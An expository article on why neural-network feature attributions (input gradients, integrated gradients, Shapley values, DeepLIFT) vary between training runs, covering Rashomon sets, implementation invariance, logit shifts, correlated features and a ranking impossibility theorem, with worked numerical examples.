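# Run-to-run instability of neural network attributions and the role of redundant internal representations

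## What attributions are and what changes between training runs

A feature attribution is a list of scores that represent how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to a particular output. Features are pixels in an image classifier, words in a text classifier, and variables such as income, age and existing debt in a credit model. Lenders and hospitals use attributions to justify decisions, engineers use them to look for faults, and scientists use them to find which variables are associated with an outcome.

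Training a neural network involves random choices, so training the same architecture twice on the same data produces two different networks. Their accuracy is usually almost the same, but their attributions for the same input can differ a great deal, whichever attribution method is used. This variation is called run-to-run instability.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, built a small example in which the right answer is known. They drew 1,000 points with four features and computed the target as −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃, plus a little noise. The target doesn't depend on x₄, and swapping x₁ with x₂ leaves it unchanged. They trained five networks with identical layers. The networks' typical test errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, which is small compared with the target's standard deviation of 4.91. Where every feature equals π/2, the true value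 is about 10.36, and the networks predicted between 9.05 and 10.05.

For that one prediction, x₂ was the most important feature and x₁ the second in four of the networks, and the order was reversed in the fifth. Neither order is right, since the two features play the same role. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them either, because the fifth network had the second-lowest error of the five. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) found similar disagreement with real data, where credit-risk networks of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

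### Three attribution methods

Here f(x) denotes the network's output for the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For a classifier, f is the score of one class. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) uses the logit, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities, because the slope of the probability approaches zero as the probability nears zero or one.

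The simplest attribution is the **input gradient**, the slope of the output in the direction of each feature:

Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient describes the network's behaviour only near x, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

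Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, needs a baseline b, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method walks in a straight line from b to x, adds up the slopes on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum exactly to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness.

The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Reveal the features one at a time in some order and note how much the output moves as feature i arrives; the Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders:

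φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The best-known family of attributions of this kind is called SHAP, as is the software that computes them.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² illustrates all three. Its value is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 2 at the input (2, 1).

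- For the input gradient, the slopes are x₂² = 1 and 2x₁x₂ = 4.
- For integrated gradients, the path is (2α, α). The slopes along it are α² and 4α², whose integrals are 1/3 and 4/3. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 1 gives 2/3 and 4/3.
- For the Shapley value, f(2, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 0, so whichever feature arrives first moves nothing and the second brings the whole 2. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1.

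| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The three methods give ratios of x₂'s attribution to x₁'s of four, two and one for the same fixed function, with no retraining. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. A test of run-to-run instability therefore has to use the same method and settings for every network.

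### What stands in for an absent feature

The most important setting is what replaces a feature while it is "unknown". This can be a single baseline or a background sample, which is a set of rows, usually from the training data, over which the method averages. In the example above, the baseline (0, 0) gives Shapley values of 1 and 1. Measured from a second row, (2, 0), x₁ has not changed, so x₂ gets the full 2. Averaging over both rows gives Shapley values of 0.5 and 1.5. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) correctly concludes that the background is part of the quantity being estimated, not merely a numerical convenience.

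Computing the attributions can also introduce randomness. With n features, an exact Shapley value for one feature requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other features, so general-purpose software samples both the sets and the background rows. The resulting variation, called explainer noise, occurs even when the network is fixed. Hwang and colleagues describe a rejected loan applicant for whom two runs of SHAP on the same trained model produced entirely different top-three features. They distinguish the model seed, which controls training, from the explainer seed, which controls the background sample. If both seeds change between runs, researchers cannot distinguish instability in the network from explainer noise.

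Shapley values also depend on how absent features are filled in from the background. *Interventional* Shapley values draw them independently of the known features, while *conditional* (or observational) Shapley values draw them from their distribution given the known features. The two are the same when features are independent and differ when features are correlated.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, and the model is f = x₁. The input to explain is (1, 1), whose output is 1/2 above the average.

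- Interventionally, learning x₂ changes nothing, so x₁ gets the whole 1/2 and x₂ gets 0.
- Conditionally, learning x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1 too, so either feature alone accounts for the full rise, and each gets 1/4.

A feature that the model never uses thus receives half the credit. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) reports a similar effect on a diabetes dataset, where a linear model ignored seven of ten features and the conditional method gave all seven nonzero scores. The paper treats this as a defect.

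Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, disagree and argue that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. They let hypothetical loan applicants set their highest-ranked features to average values. Predicted default risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, since a conditional ranking can include features the model doesn't use, and changing those does nothing. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40.

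The interventional version evaluates the model on combinations such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data, where training does little to constrain its output. The conditional version needs an estimate of the data distribution, and a naive estimate fails badly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that with such an estimate, if every feature value of an input is unique in the training set, all features get the same score regardless of the model. SHAP software mostly computes the interventional version.

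### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, and through it fixes every random choice in a training run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, vary three such choices separately:

- **Initial weights.** Training adjusts the weights step by step from random starting values, and different starts can lead to different final networks.
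- **Batch order.** The network sees the training examples in small batches and updates its weights after each, so a different order means a different path.
- **Dropout masks.** Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step; the mask is the list of units that are off. After training all units are on again, and the finished network is deterministic.

Fewer things change between runs when people fine-tune a pretrained language model. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026), the seed set the data order, the dropout and the starting weights of the final classification layer. The rest of the network started from the same pretrained weights every time.

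Some well-known experiments change more than the seed. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) varied the dropout rate, which is a setting rather than a random choice, and Black and colleagues also removed single training examples. The differences these changes cause are not run-to-run instability in the strict sense. Even fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a run, because software and hardware can add nondeterminism.

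A network's *capacity* is the range of functions its architecture can represent. Choices such as width and depth limit capacity before training begins, and changing the seed does not affect it. *Redundancy* is a property of a trained network, and means that several units or pathways carry the same information or can do the same job.

### Equally good models

The set of models among which a seed in effect picks has a name. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given class whose loss L is within a tolerance ε of the best:

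R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }, where L* is the lowest loss in the class.

The name "Rashomon" goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it in 2001 from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Definitions of the Rashomon set vary slightly. Laberge and colleagues use a fixed bound, L(f) ≤ ε, so the set can be empty.

Nobody can list every model in a neural network's Rashomon set, so Apicella and colleagues build an empirical one. They train 100 networks per condition and keep those whose accuracy is within ε of the best in the pool. This set contains only models that ordinary training reaches, so the spread of attributions across seeds can understate the spread over the full set. Retraining alone therefore cannot support a claim about all good models.

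Models in the set can differ in their predictions. Apicella and colleagues measure this by ambiguity, the fraction of test inputs on which at least two of the models predict different classes. Models can also agree on the prediction but differ in the attribution, which is more surprising. If one network approves a loan and another refuses it, we would expect their attributions to differ. Apicella and colleagues therefore compare attributions only between models that predict the same class for the input, and Loncour and colleagues use only texts to which all their models assign the same label.

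The filter is coarse, since two networks can pass it with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Under a complete method, the scores sum to the output minus a reference value, so networks with different outputs usually have different scores. In the opening example, the predictions ranged over a full unit, which could explain why one network's scores were larger overall, but not why x₁ and x₂ changed places.

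### Measuring agreement

Suppose two runs give these attributions for four features of the same input:

a = (10, 3, 2, 1) and b = (10, 1, 2, 3)

| Measure | How to compute it | a against b |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Σ aᵢbᵢ divided by the product of the two lengths | 0.96 |
| Top-2 overlap | features in both top-2 lists, divided by 2 | 0.5 |
| Spearman rank correlation | ordinary correlation of the ranks | 0.2 |
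| Flipped pairs | share of feature pairs whose order reverses | 3 of 6 |

By cosine similarity, the maps are nearly identical, because one large score dominates the sum. The other measures show little agreement, since two random orderings of four features would also, on average, share half of their top two and flip half of their pairs. The reverse can happen too. The maps (4, 3, 2, 1) and (40, 3, 2, 1) rank the features identically but have a cosine similarity of only 0.79.

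So a stability score means little unless the measure is named. Hwang and colleagues found that plain distance between attribution vectors can suggest stability even when the top features change. Watson and colleagues reject cosine similarity as too coarse and instead train a classifier to tell one network's attribution maps from another's. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the consistency of the pair is 1 − 2|M − 0.5|, which is 1 when the classifier performs at chance and 0 when it is always right. A small but systematic offset is enough for perfect separation, so maps with a consistency near zero are distinguishable but may still be close together.

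Many studies rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. This hides cases where a feature counts for a decision in one network and against it in another. Black and colleagues observed such sign changes in their credit models.

With many runs in place of two, one can compare the average map with the scatter around it. Woerl and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an image's attributions as

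SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ holds the mean score of each pixel over the runs, σ holds the standard deviations, and ‖·‖ is the length of the vector. Below 1, the noise is larger than the signal. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use the same term for something else, the SNR of a pair of features: the gap between their mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the difference between them over runs. Their scores are also global, describing a feature's importance to the model as a whole and not to one prediction. The pairwise version bears directly on the flip rate, the share of retrainings in which two features change places. They illustrate it with a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio each come out on top in about half of 20 retrainings.

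The two ratios can differ greatly on the same data. If a and b above are the only two runs, the means are (10, 2, 2, 2) and the standard deviations are (0, 1, 0, 1), so the SNR of the whole map is about 7.5, which looks excellent. The difference between the second and fourth features is +2 in one run and −2 in the other, so its mean is zero and the pair's SNR is also zero.

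## Why networks that agree on the data can have different attributions

Two networks with different weights are *exactly equivalent* if they give the same output on every possible input. They are *on-data equivalent* if they give the same output on inputs from the data distribution but may differ elsewhere. Training compares outputs with targets only on data, so it can enforce at most on-data equivalence. Exactly equivalent networks have the same input gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, but networks that agree only on the data can have very different ones.

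### Splitting a hidden unit

Take a hidden unit with output h(x) = ReLU(w·x + c), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its outgoing weight is v, so it adds v·h(x) to the network's output. Now replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights and the outgoing weights tv and (1 − t)v. Together they add

tv·h(x) + (1 − t)v·h(x) = v·h(x)

which is what the single unit added. This holds for every input and every t, including values such as 3 or −2. This is redundancy in its plainest form.

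According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), if nothing is assumed about the activation function, the only ways to add hidden units without changing the network's function are to copy units like this or to add units whose outgoing weights cancel. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) uses a version of the split that also rescales the incoming weights, and proves that if the original network satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of its training problem, so does the split network.

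Suppose h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) and v = 2, and the input is (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The output is 10.

- **Input gradient.** The slopes through the two copies are t·(2, 6) and (1 − t)·(2, 6), which add up to (2, 6).
- **Integrated gradients.** The slopes are the same at every point of the path, so the scores are (4, 6).
- **Shapley values.** These use only outputs. Since f(2, 0) = 4, f(0, 1) = 6 and f(2, 1) = 10, the scores are again (4, 6).

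None of these results depends on t, but the hidden units' scores do. If a unit's score is its activation times its outgoing weight, the copies get 10t and 10(1 − t). With t = 1/2, each gets 5. With t = 1, one gets 10 and the other 0, so the second copy looks irrelevant. With t = 3, the scores are 30 and −20. Srinivas makes the wider point in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that an invertible transformation can make a hidden representation unintelligible without changing what the model does.

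Sundararajan and colleagues use the term **implementation invariance** for the requirement that networks computing exactly the same function always receive identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to the network's internals. They also note that if an architecture has more degrees of freedom than it needs to represent a function, training from different initializations can produce different weights for that function. They consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on which weights training produces.

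The input gradient satisfies the axiom because a derivative is a property of the function. Integrated gradients are computed from derivatives and Shapley values from outputs, so both satisfy it too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) includes SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, among the methods that satisfy it. The axiom assumes that the attribution method uses the same settings for both networks, a condition that *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) stresses for its own variant.

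So if two runs give different scores under one of these methods, with the same settings and no explainer noise, the networks have learned different functions. Internal redundancy alone cannot change the attributions. It could still affect which function a network learns, but showing that requires evidence about training.

The attribution method determines where the functions must differ, and these places need not contain any data. If the input gradients at x differ, the functions differ arbitrarily close to x. If the integrated gradients differ, the functions differ on or next to the line from the baseline to x. If the Shapley values differ, the functions differ on at least one of the inputs used to compute v(S), many of which mix values from x with values from the background.

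### Methods that pass credit back layer by layer

Some methods break the axiom. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT start with the output and distribute it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input features. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value at the input with its value at the baseline and uses the ratios of these changes in place of slopes. The split unit doesn't affect the basic versions of either method, because the credit that flows back through the copies adds up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues found a pair of networks that does affect them:

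f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The two networks compute exactly the same function. When x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1), so the outputs match. When x₁ is below 1, the value inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both outputs are 0.

At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's calculation for f is:

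1. The value inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, a rise of 2. The output rises by 1, so the ratio is 1/2.
2. The feature x₁ contributes 3 to the inner rise and x₂ contributes −1.
3. Multiplying by 1/2 gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

For g, the inner value goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The branch for x₁ rises by 2 and the branch for x₂ contributes −1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Each network's scores add up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. LRP, like DeepLIFT, gives the two networks different scores.

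The scores differ because the two networks subtract the 1 at different points. g subtracts it inside x₁'s branch, which lowers only x₁'s score, while f subtracts it after the branches meet, which scales both scores down. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by noting that the chain rule holds for gradients but not in general for these ratios. The ratios do multiply correctly along a single chain of units, because the intermediate changes cancel. The mismatch can arise only at a unit that combines several inputs, as almost every unit in a real network does.

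Multiplication can also make attributions depend on a network's internal arrangement. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain bilinear layers, which multiply two computed quantities together. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that LRP's rules for such layers violate implementation invariance. To see how this can happen, suppose a rule splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. Then x₃ gets half the credit if the network computes (x₁x₂)·x₃, but a quarter if it computes x₁·(x₂x₃). With methods like these, internal arrangement can contribute to run-to-run instability even if every run learns exactly the same function.

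### Two features that are always equal

Suppose now that two features are always equal, like the same temperature recorded in two columns, and that both have mean zero. Consider the family of functions

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

In the data, x₁ = x₂, so the output equals their common value for every a, and all members of the family have the same loss. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0), the mean of the data.

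The slopes are a and 1 − a. Because they are constant and each feature changes by 1, integrated gradients also give (a, 1 − a). For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, as Chen and colleagues note, which again gives (a, 1 − a).

Conditional Shapley values, by contrast, are 1/2 for each feature, whatever the value of a. As in the earlier example of equal features, learning either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first accounts for the whole rise of 1, and each feature comes first in half of the orderings.

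| a | Function | Gradient, integrated gradients, interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 1/2 | x₁/2 + x₂/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 0 | x₂ | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 3 | 3x₁ − 2x₂ | (3, −2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

In the last row x₂ even appears to count against the output. No test on the data could distinguish this model from the others.

The data vary only in the direction in which both features rise together, so they determine only the slope in that direction, which is a + (1 − a) = 1. In the direction in which x₁ rises and x₂ falls, the slope is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, and no data point constrains it. Integrated gradients depends on this unconstrained slope even when its path is realistic. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the line x₁ = x₂, but the slope for one feature is the rate of change when that feature moves alone, off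 the line. Interventional Shapley values also depend on outputs off the line, at combinations such as (1, 0).

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla et al., 2020) describes the general case. If n features vary in only d independent ways, the data satisfy n − d constraints, each of which sets an expression in the features to zero. Adding any multiple of these expressions to any of the model's n inputs leaves its outputs on the data unchanged. This gives a family of functions with n(n − d) free parameters that all agree on the data. In the example above, the constraint is x₁ − x₂ = 0, and f is x₂ + a(x₁ − x₂).

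Real features are more often strongly correlated than identical. When they are only correlated, the loss does depend on a, though perhaps only slightly. Theorems on correlated features cover this case.

### The cost of the stable answer

Conditional Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs on the data, so they are the same for any two networks that agree on the data. If two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on every data point, each v(S) also differs by at most ε, because it is an average of those outputs. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two v(S) values, so it differs by at most 2ε.

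The drawback, as before, is that a feature the model ignores gets credit, here x₂ in the table's first row. No complete method can always give ignored features zero and still have the stability that comes from depending only on outputs on the data. Such a method would give the same pair of scores to f = x₁ as to f = x₂, because the two models agree on the data. Both scores would then have to be zero, since f = x₁ ignores x₂ and f = x₂ ignores x₁. But the output at (1, 1) is 1 above the output at the baseline, so a complete method's scores must sum to 1.

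People disagree about which of these properties to give up. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes an axiom under which features that become identical should typically get equal scores, and faults DeepLIFT because its scores keep the ratio of the weights. Sundararajan and Najmi instead take as an axiom that features the model doesn't use get a score of zero. They warn that otherwise a fairness auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores.

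Chen and colleagues show the effect on real data, using a linear model trained on survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it among the features to explain, its conditional Shapley values were not zero, and the other features' importance fell. They suggest this could help detect when a model depends on a sensitive attribute through correlated features, even if its developers left the attribute out.

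Frye and colleagues base their main argument for conditional values on that use. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional importance of sex was zero in the fine-tuned one. The conditional values were similar for both networks. They interpret this to mean that the fine-tuned network had much the same bias, which the interventional score concealed.

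That is a fair objection to using interventional values as evidence of fairness, but it doesn't make conditional values a better description of how the network computes its output. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfect model, conditional values measure how well each feature predicts the label, whatever the model does internally. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training a separate model on every subset of the ten features. The gain in accuracy from each feature matched the conditional values of one model trained on all ten. Conditional values are stable across equally good models largely because they describe the data, which the models share.

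*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the debate over indirect influence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who object that using conditional values confuses association with causation. It also cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that computing interventional values means evaluating the model where no data occur, and that these values can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features, like the (3, −2) above.

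In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise that draws absent features as interventional values do but discards combinations outside a chosen region around the data. When the features are moderately correlated, the scores can reflect how the model uses a feature without depending on the model's behaviour far from the data. When the two features are equal, the method can't do both. If the region is narrow, fixing x₁ = 1 leaves only values of x₂ near 1, so the scores return to about (1/2, 1/2) for every a.

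Only the exact conditional values are this stable. For data with many features, Frye and colleagues estimate them by training further neural networks. Those networks also depend on their random seeds, so some of the variation can return as explainer noise.

### Same labels, arbitrary gradients

For a classifier, people often care only about the label. Black and colleagues prove that labels constrain gradients hardly at all.

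Let H be a classifier that labels each input +1 or −1 by the sign of a score h(x), and let g be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function, even one unrelated to h. Then for every ε > 0 there is another score ĥ whose sign gives the same label as H on every input, and whose gradient equals that of g at every input farther than ε/2 from H's decision boundary.

The proof constructs ĥ by sliding g up and down:

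1. Divide the input space into connected regions within which H gives a single label.
2. In each region labelled +1, add a constant to g that makes it positive throughout. In each region labelled −1, subtract a constant that makes it negative throughout. The signs now match H's labels, and adding a constant changes no slope.
3. The pieces don't yet meet at the boundary. Within ε/2 of it, multiply by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary. This factor falls from 1 to 0 as the boundary approaches, so the pieces join at zero without changing sign.

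Suppose H's label is the sign of x₁, and g = sin(x₂). Outside a thin strip around x₁ = 0, the constructed score is sin(x₂) + c for positive x₁ and sin(x₂) − c for negative x₁, where c is a constant slightly above 1. Only x₁ affects the label, but the gradient outside the strip is (0, cos x₂), so only x₂ has a nonzero attribution there.

Integrated gradients are less likely to give misleading attributions when the baseline has the opposite label. A path from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) crosses the strip, where the score rises steeply, and x₁ gets all the attribution. If the baseline is outside the strip and on the same side of the boundary as the input, x₁ gets none.

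The theorem guarantees the same predicted labels but not the same confidence. The score ĥ can be small where h was large, and the loss that classifiers usually minimise depends on confidence. Black and colleagues say that models with identical predictions are likely to have similar loss, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Even if two networks' scores also match closely, their gradients can differ. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding a small, rapid wave ε·sin(mx) to a function changes its value by at most ε but its slope by as much as mε. In the example of two equal features, adding 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to the model leaves its output unchanged on all the data and changes it by at most 0.01 elsewhere. At (1, 1), the input gradient changes by +10 for x₁ and −10 for x₂. Integrated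 gradients change by the same amounts, because the wave is steepest all along the line x₁ = x₂. The Shapley values measured from (0, 0) change by only about 0.008.

Networks that agree on the data can therefore have different attributions for two separate reasons. Interventional Shapley values differ when the networks' outputs differ appreciably away from the data. Gradient-based scores can differ even when the outputs are nearly the same everywhere, if the functions are allowed to be rough.

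### Adding one function to every logit

A classifier usually turns its logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Now add the same quantity q(x) to every logit. It may depend on the input in any way, provided that it is the same for all classes. Each term gains a factor exp(q(x)), which cancels:

exp(z_c + q) / Σ_j exp(z_j + q) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

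Adding the same function q(x) to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves the loss and the probabilities on every input unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of q. For example, suppose a two-class network has the logits 2x₁ and 0. Adding 5x₂ to both changes the gradient of the first logit from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so x₂ now appears more important than x₁, even though x₂ has no effect on either probability.

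Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of an individual logit is meaningless. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrate the effect in VGG19, a pretrained image classifier. They increased every logit by ten times the total activation at the upper-left position of the last pooling layer, then used Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from gradients at a late layer. The heatmaps for the probabilities were unchanged, but those for the logits were strongly distorted and highlighted the upper-left corner, whether the class to locate was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

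This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, which applies to whichever output one chooses to explain. The two networks are exactly equivalent if that output is a probability, but not if it is a logit. A user who compares classifiers by their predictions would still call them the same model.

Using probabilities removes the ambiguity, but as mentioned earlier, their slopes vanish when the network is very confident. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, since the shift cancels and the difference doesn't level off as the probability nears one. In the two-class example, its gradient is (2, 0) before and after the shift. Using the difference requires choosing a class to compare against. The argument also assumes that the shift enters just before softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) notes that some models first squash each logit with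 a nonlinear function, and a common shift made before the squashing does change the predictions.

### What training does with this freedom

These arguments prove that such networks exist, but not that training finds them, or how often. Black and colleagues put no limit on the size of the network needed to represent ĥ, and a finite ReLU network, whose output is piecewise linear, can only approximate most choices of g. Lerma and Lucas built their shift by hand, and Frye and colleagues needed an extra penalty. Run-to-run instability, however, concerns what ordinary training produces when only the seed changes.

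In a linear model with two features that are equal on every example (x₁ = x₂), the loss has the same derivative with respect to their weights, w₁ and w₂, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum moves to the correct value of 1, while their difference keeps its initial value, which depends on the random seed. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1), they end at (0.7, 0.3), and x₁ ranks first. If they start at (−0.2, 0.4), they end at (0.2, 0.8), and x₂ ranks first.

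The seed therefore determines the ranking, and minimizing the loss doesn't correct it. But different seeds produce a much narrower range of models than the existence argument allows. Training would reach the model with a = 3 only if the weights started 5 apart, and usual initial values are much closer together. A small penalty on the squared weights shrinks the difference towards zero, so with enough training every seed ends with equal weights.

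The logit shift has a similar explanation. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits therefore sum to zero over the classes. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the final layer's weights also sum to zero over the classes, so the sum of those weights keeps its random initial value. This makes the average logit a random combination of the last hidden layer's features, different for each seed, and it is part of every logit's attribution. Weight decay shrinks this random component, and its effect on attributions depends on its size relative to the learned weights.

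No comparably simple calculation covers all the layers of a deep network, so the evidence there has to come from trained models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows how strongly the choice among models that predict almost equally well can depend on the training objective. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, combining 100 strengths of a penalty on squared weights with 100 ways of splitting the data. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed by 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy, but the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 splits under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. A logistic regression with such a penalty has a single best solution, so once training has converged, the model depends only on the penalty and the data, not on the seed.

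Bensmail also trained a deep network on the same data with different seeds. In most runs, the attributions for a class's logit had the same direction, but in a minority they had the opposite direction. One possible reason is that only differences between logits affect the prediction, so all the logits can shift together without changing it.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradients look so structured in ordinary image classifiers if they could be arbitrary. They trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes, adding different penalties to the loss. Penalising the size of the gradients lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. To test the gradients, they set the pixels with the smallest gradients to an average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. The penalised network's gradients were better at finding dispensable pixels, even when the unpenalised network classified the altered images.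 Small changes to the objective can therefore improve gradients considerably with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary gradient descent may contain a weak penalty of this kind, but leave the question open.

Black and colleagues retrained networks with different seeds and found that the gradients were related but not identical. Unrelated gradients would give a rank correlation near zero between two runs' attributions for the same input. The correlation averaged 0.25 for networks trained on German credit data and 0.83 for networks that predict income from census data. Within a single network, attributions for different inputs had correlations of 0.01 and 0.09, respectively. The gradients vary far less between runs than the theorem permits, and how much they vary depends heavily on the dataset.

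## How correlated inputs make feature rankings unstable

Both networks and their input data can be redundant. Two input features are redundant to the extent that each predicts the other, regardless of how a network is trained. Either kind of redundancy can occur without the other. For example, a network that reads a single temperature column through ten identical hidden units is highly redundant, but there is only one input feature to attribute its output to. A linear model with two identical temperature columns as inputs has no redundant units, but training can put the weight on either column.

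Columns in real data are more often correlated than identical. Suppose two features each have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is ρ, and the best linear model gives both a weight of 1. Moving an amount d of weight from the second to the first changes each prediction by d(x₁ − x₂). The variance of x₁ − x₂ is 2(1 − ρ), so the mean squared error rises by

2d²(1 − ρ)

With d = 0.5, the weights become 1.5 and 0.5, and the first feature looks three times as important as the second. The extra error is 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated, 0.05 if ρ = 0.9 and 0.005 if ρ = 0.99. When ρ is near 1, the relative importance of the two features can therefore differ greatly between models with almost the same error.

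Caraker and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth losses that rise in every direction from their minimum. The result does not cover networks with redundant units, because moving outgoing weight between two copies of a unit leaves the loss unchanged. Caraker and colleagues conjecture that it extends to very wide networks.

### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem is more general and concerns rankings. Each model f gives every feature j an importance φⱼ(f), such as its average absolute Shapley value over many inputs. They define three properties that a ranking of the features might have:

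- **Faithful** to f: it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable**: it is the same for every model.
- **Complete**: for any two features, it puts one above the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The only assumption is what they call the Rashomon property. For any two features in the same correlated group, one model in the class gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. The theorem says that no ranking can then be faithful to every model, stable and complete. The proof is short:

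1. Take two models with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′).
2. A complete ranking puts one feature above the other. Suppose it puts j above k. (In the opposite case, exchange the roles of f and f′.)
3. A stable ranking puts j above k for f′ too.
4. A ranking faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

The definition of faithfulness is stronger than this argument needs. It requires a ranking to order two features whenever a model's scores for them differ, so a ranking that ties j with k is unfaithful to both models. Faithfulness and stability then conflict even without completeness. Giving up completeness resolves the conflict only if "faithful" means just that the ranking never reverses a model's order. That weaker definition allows ties, which Caraker and colleagues choose. They average the scores over many trained models, a method they call DASH, and report features as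 tied if the averages are too close to separate.

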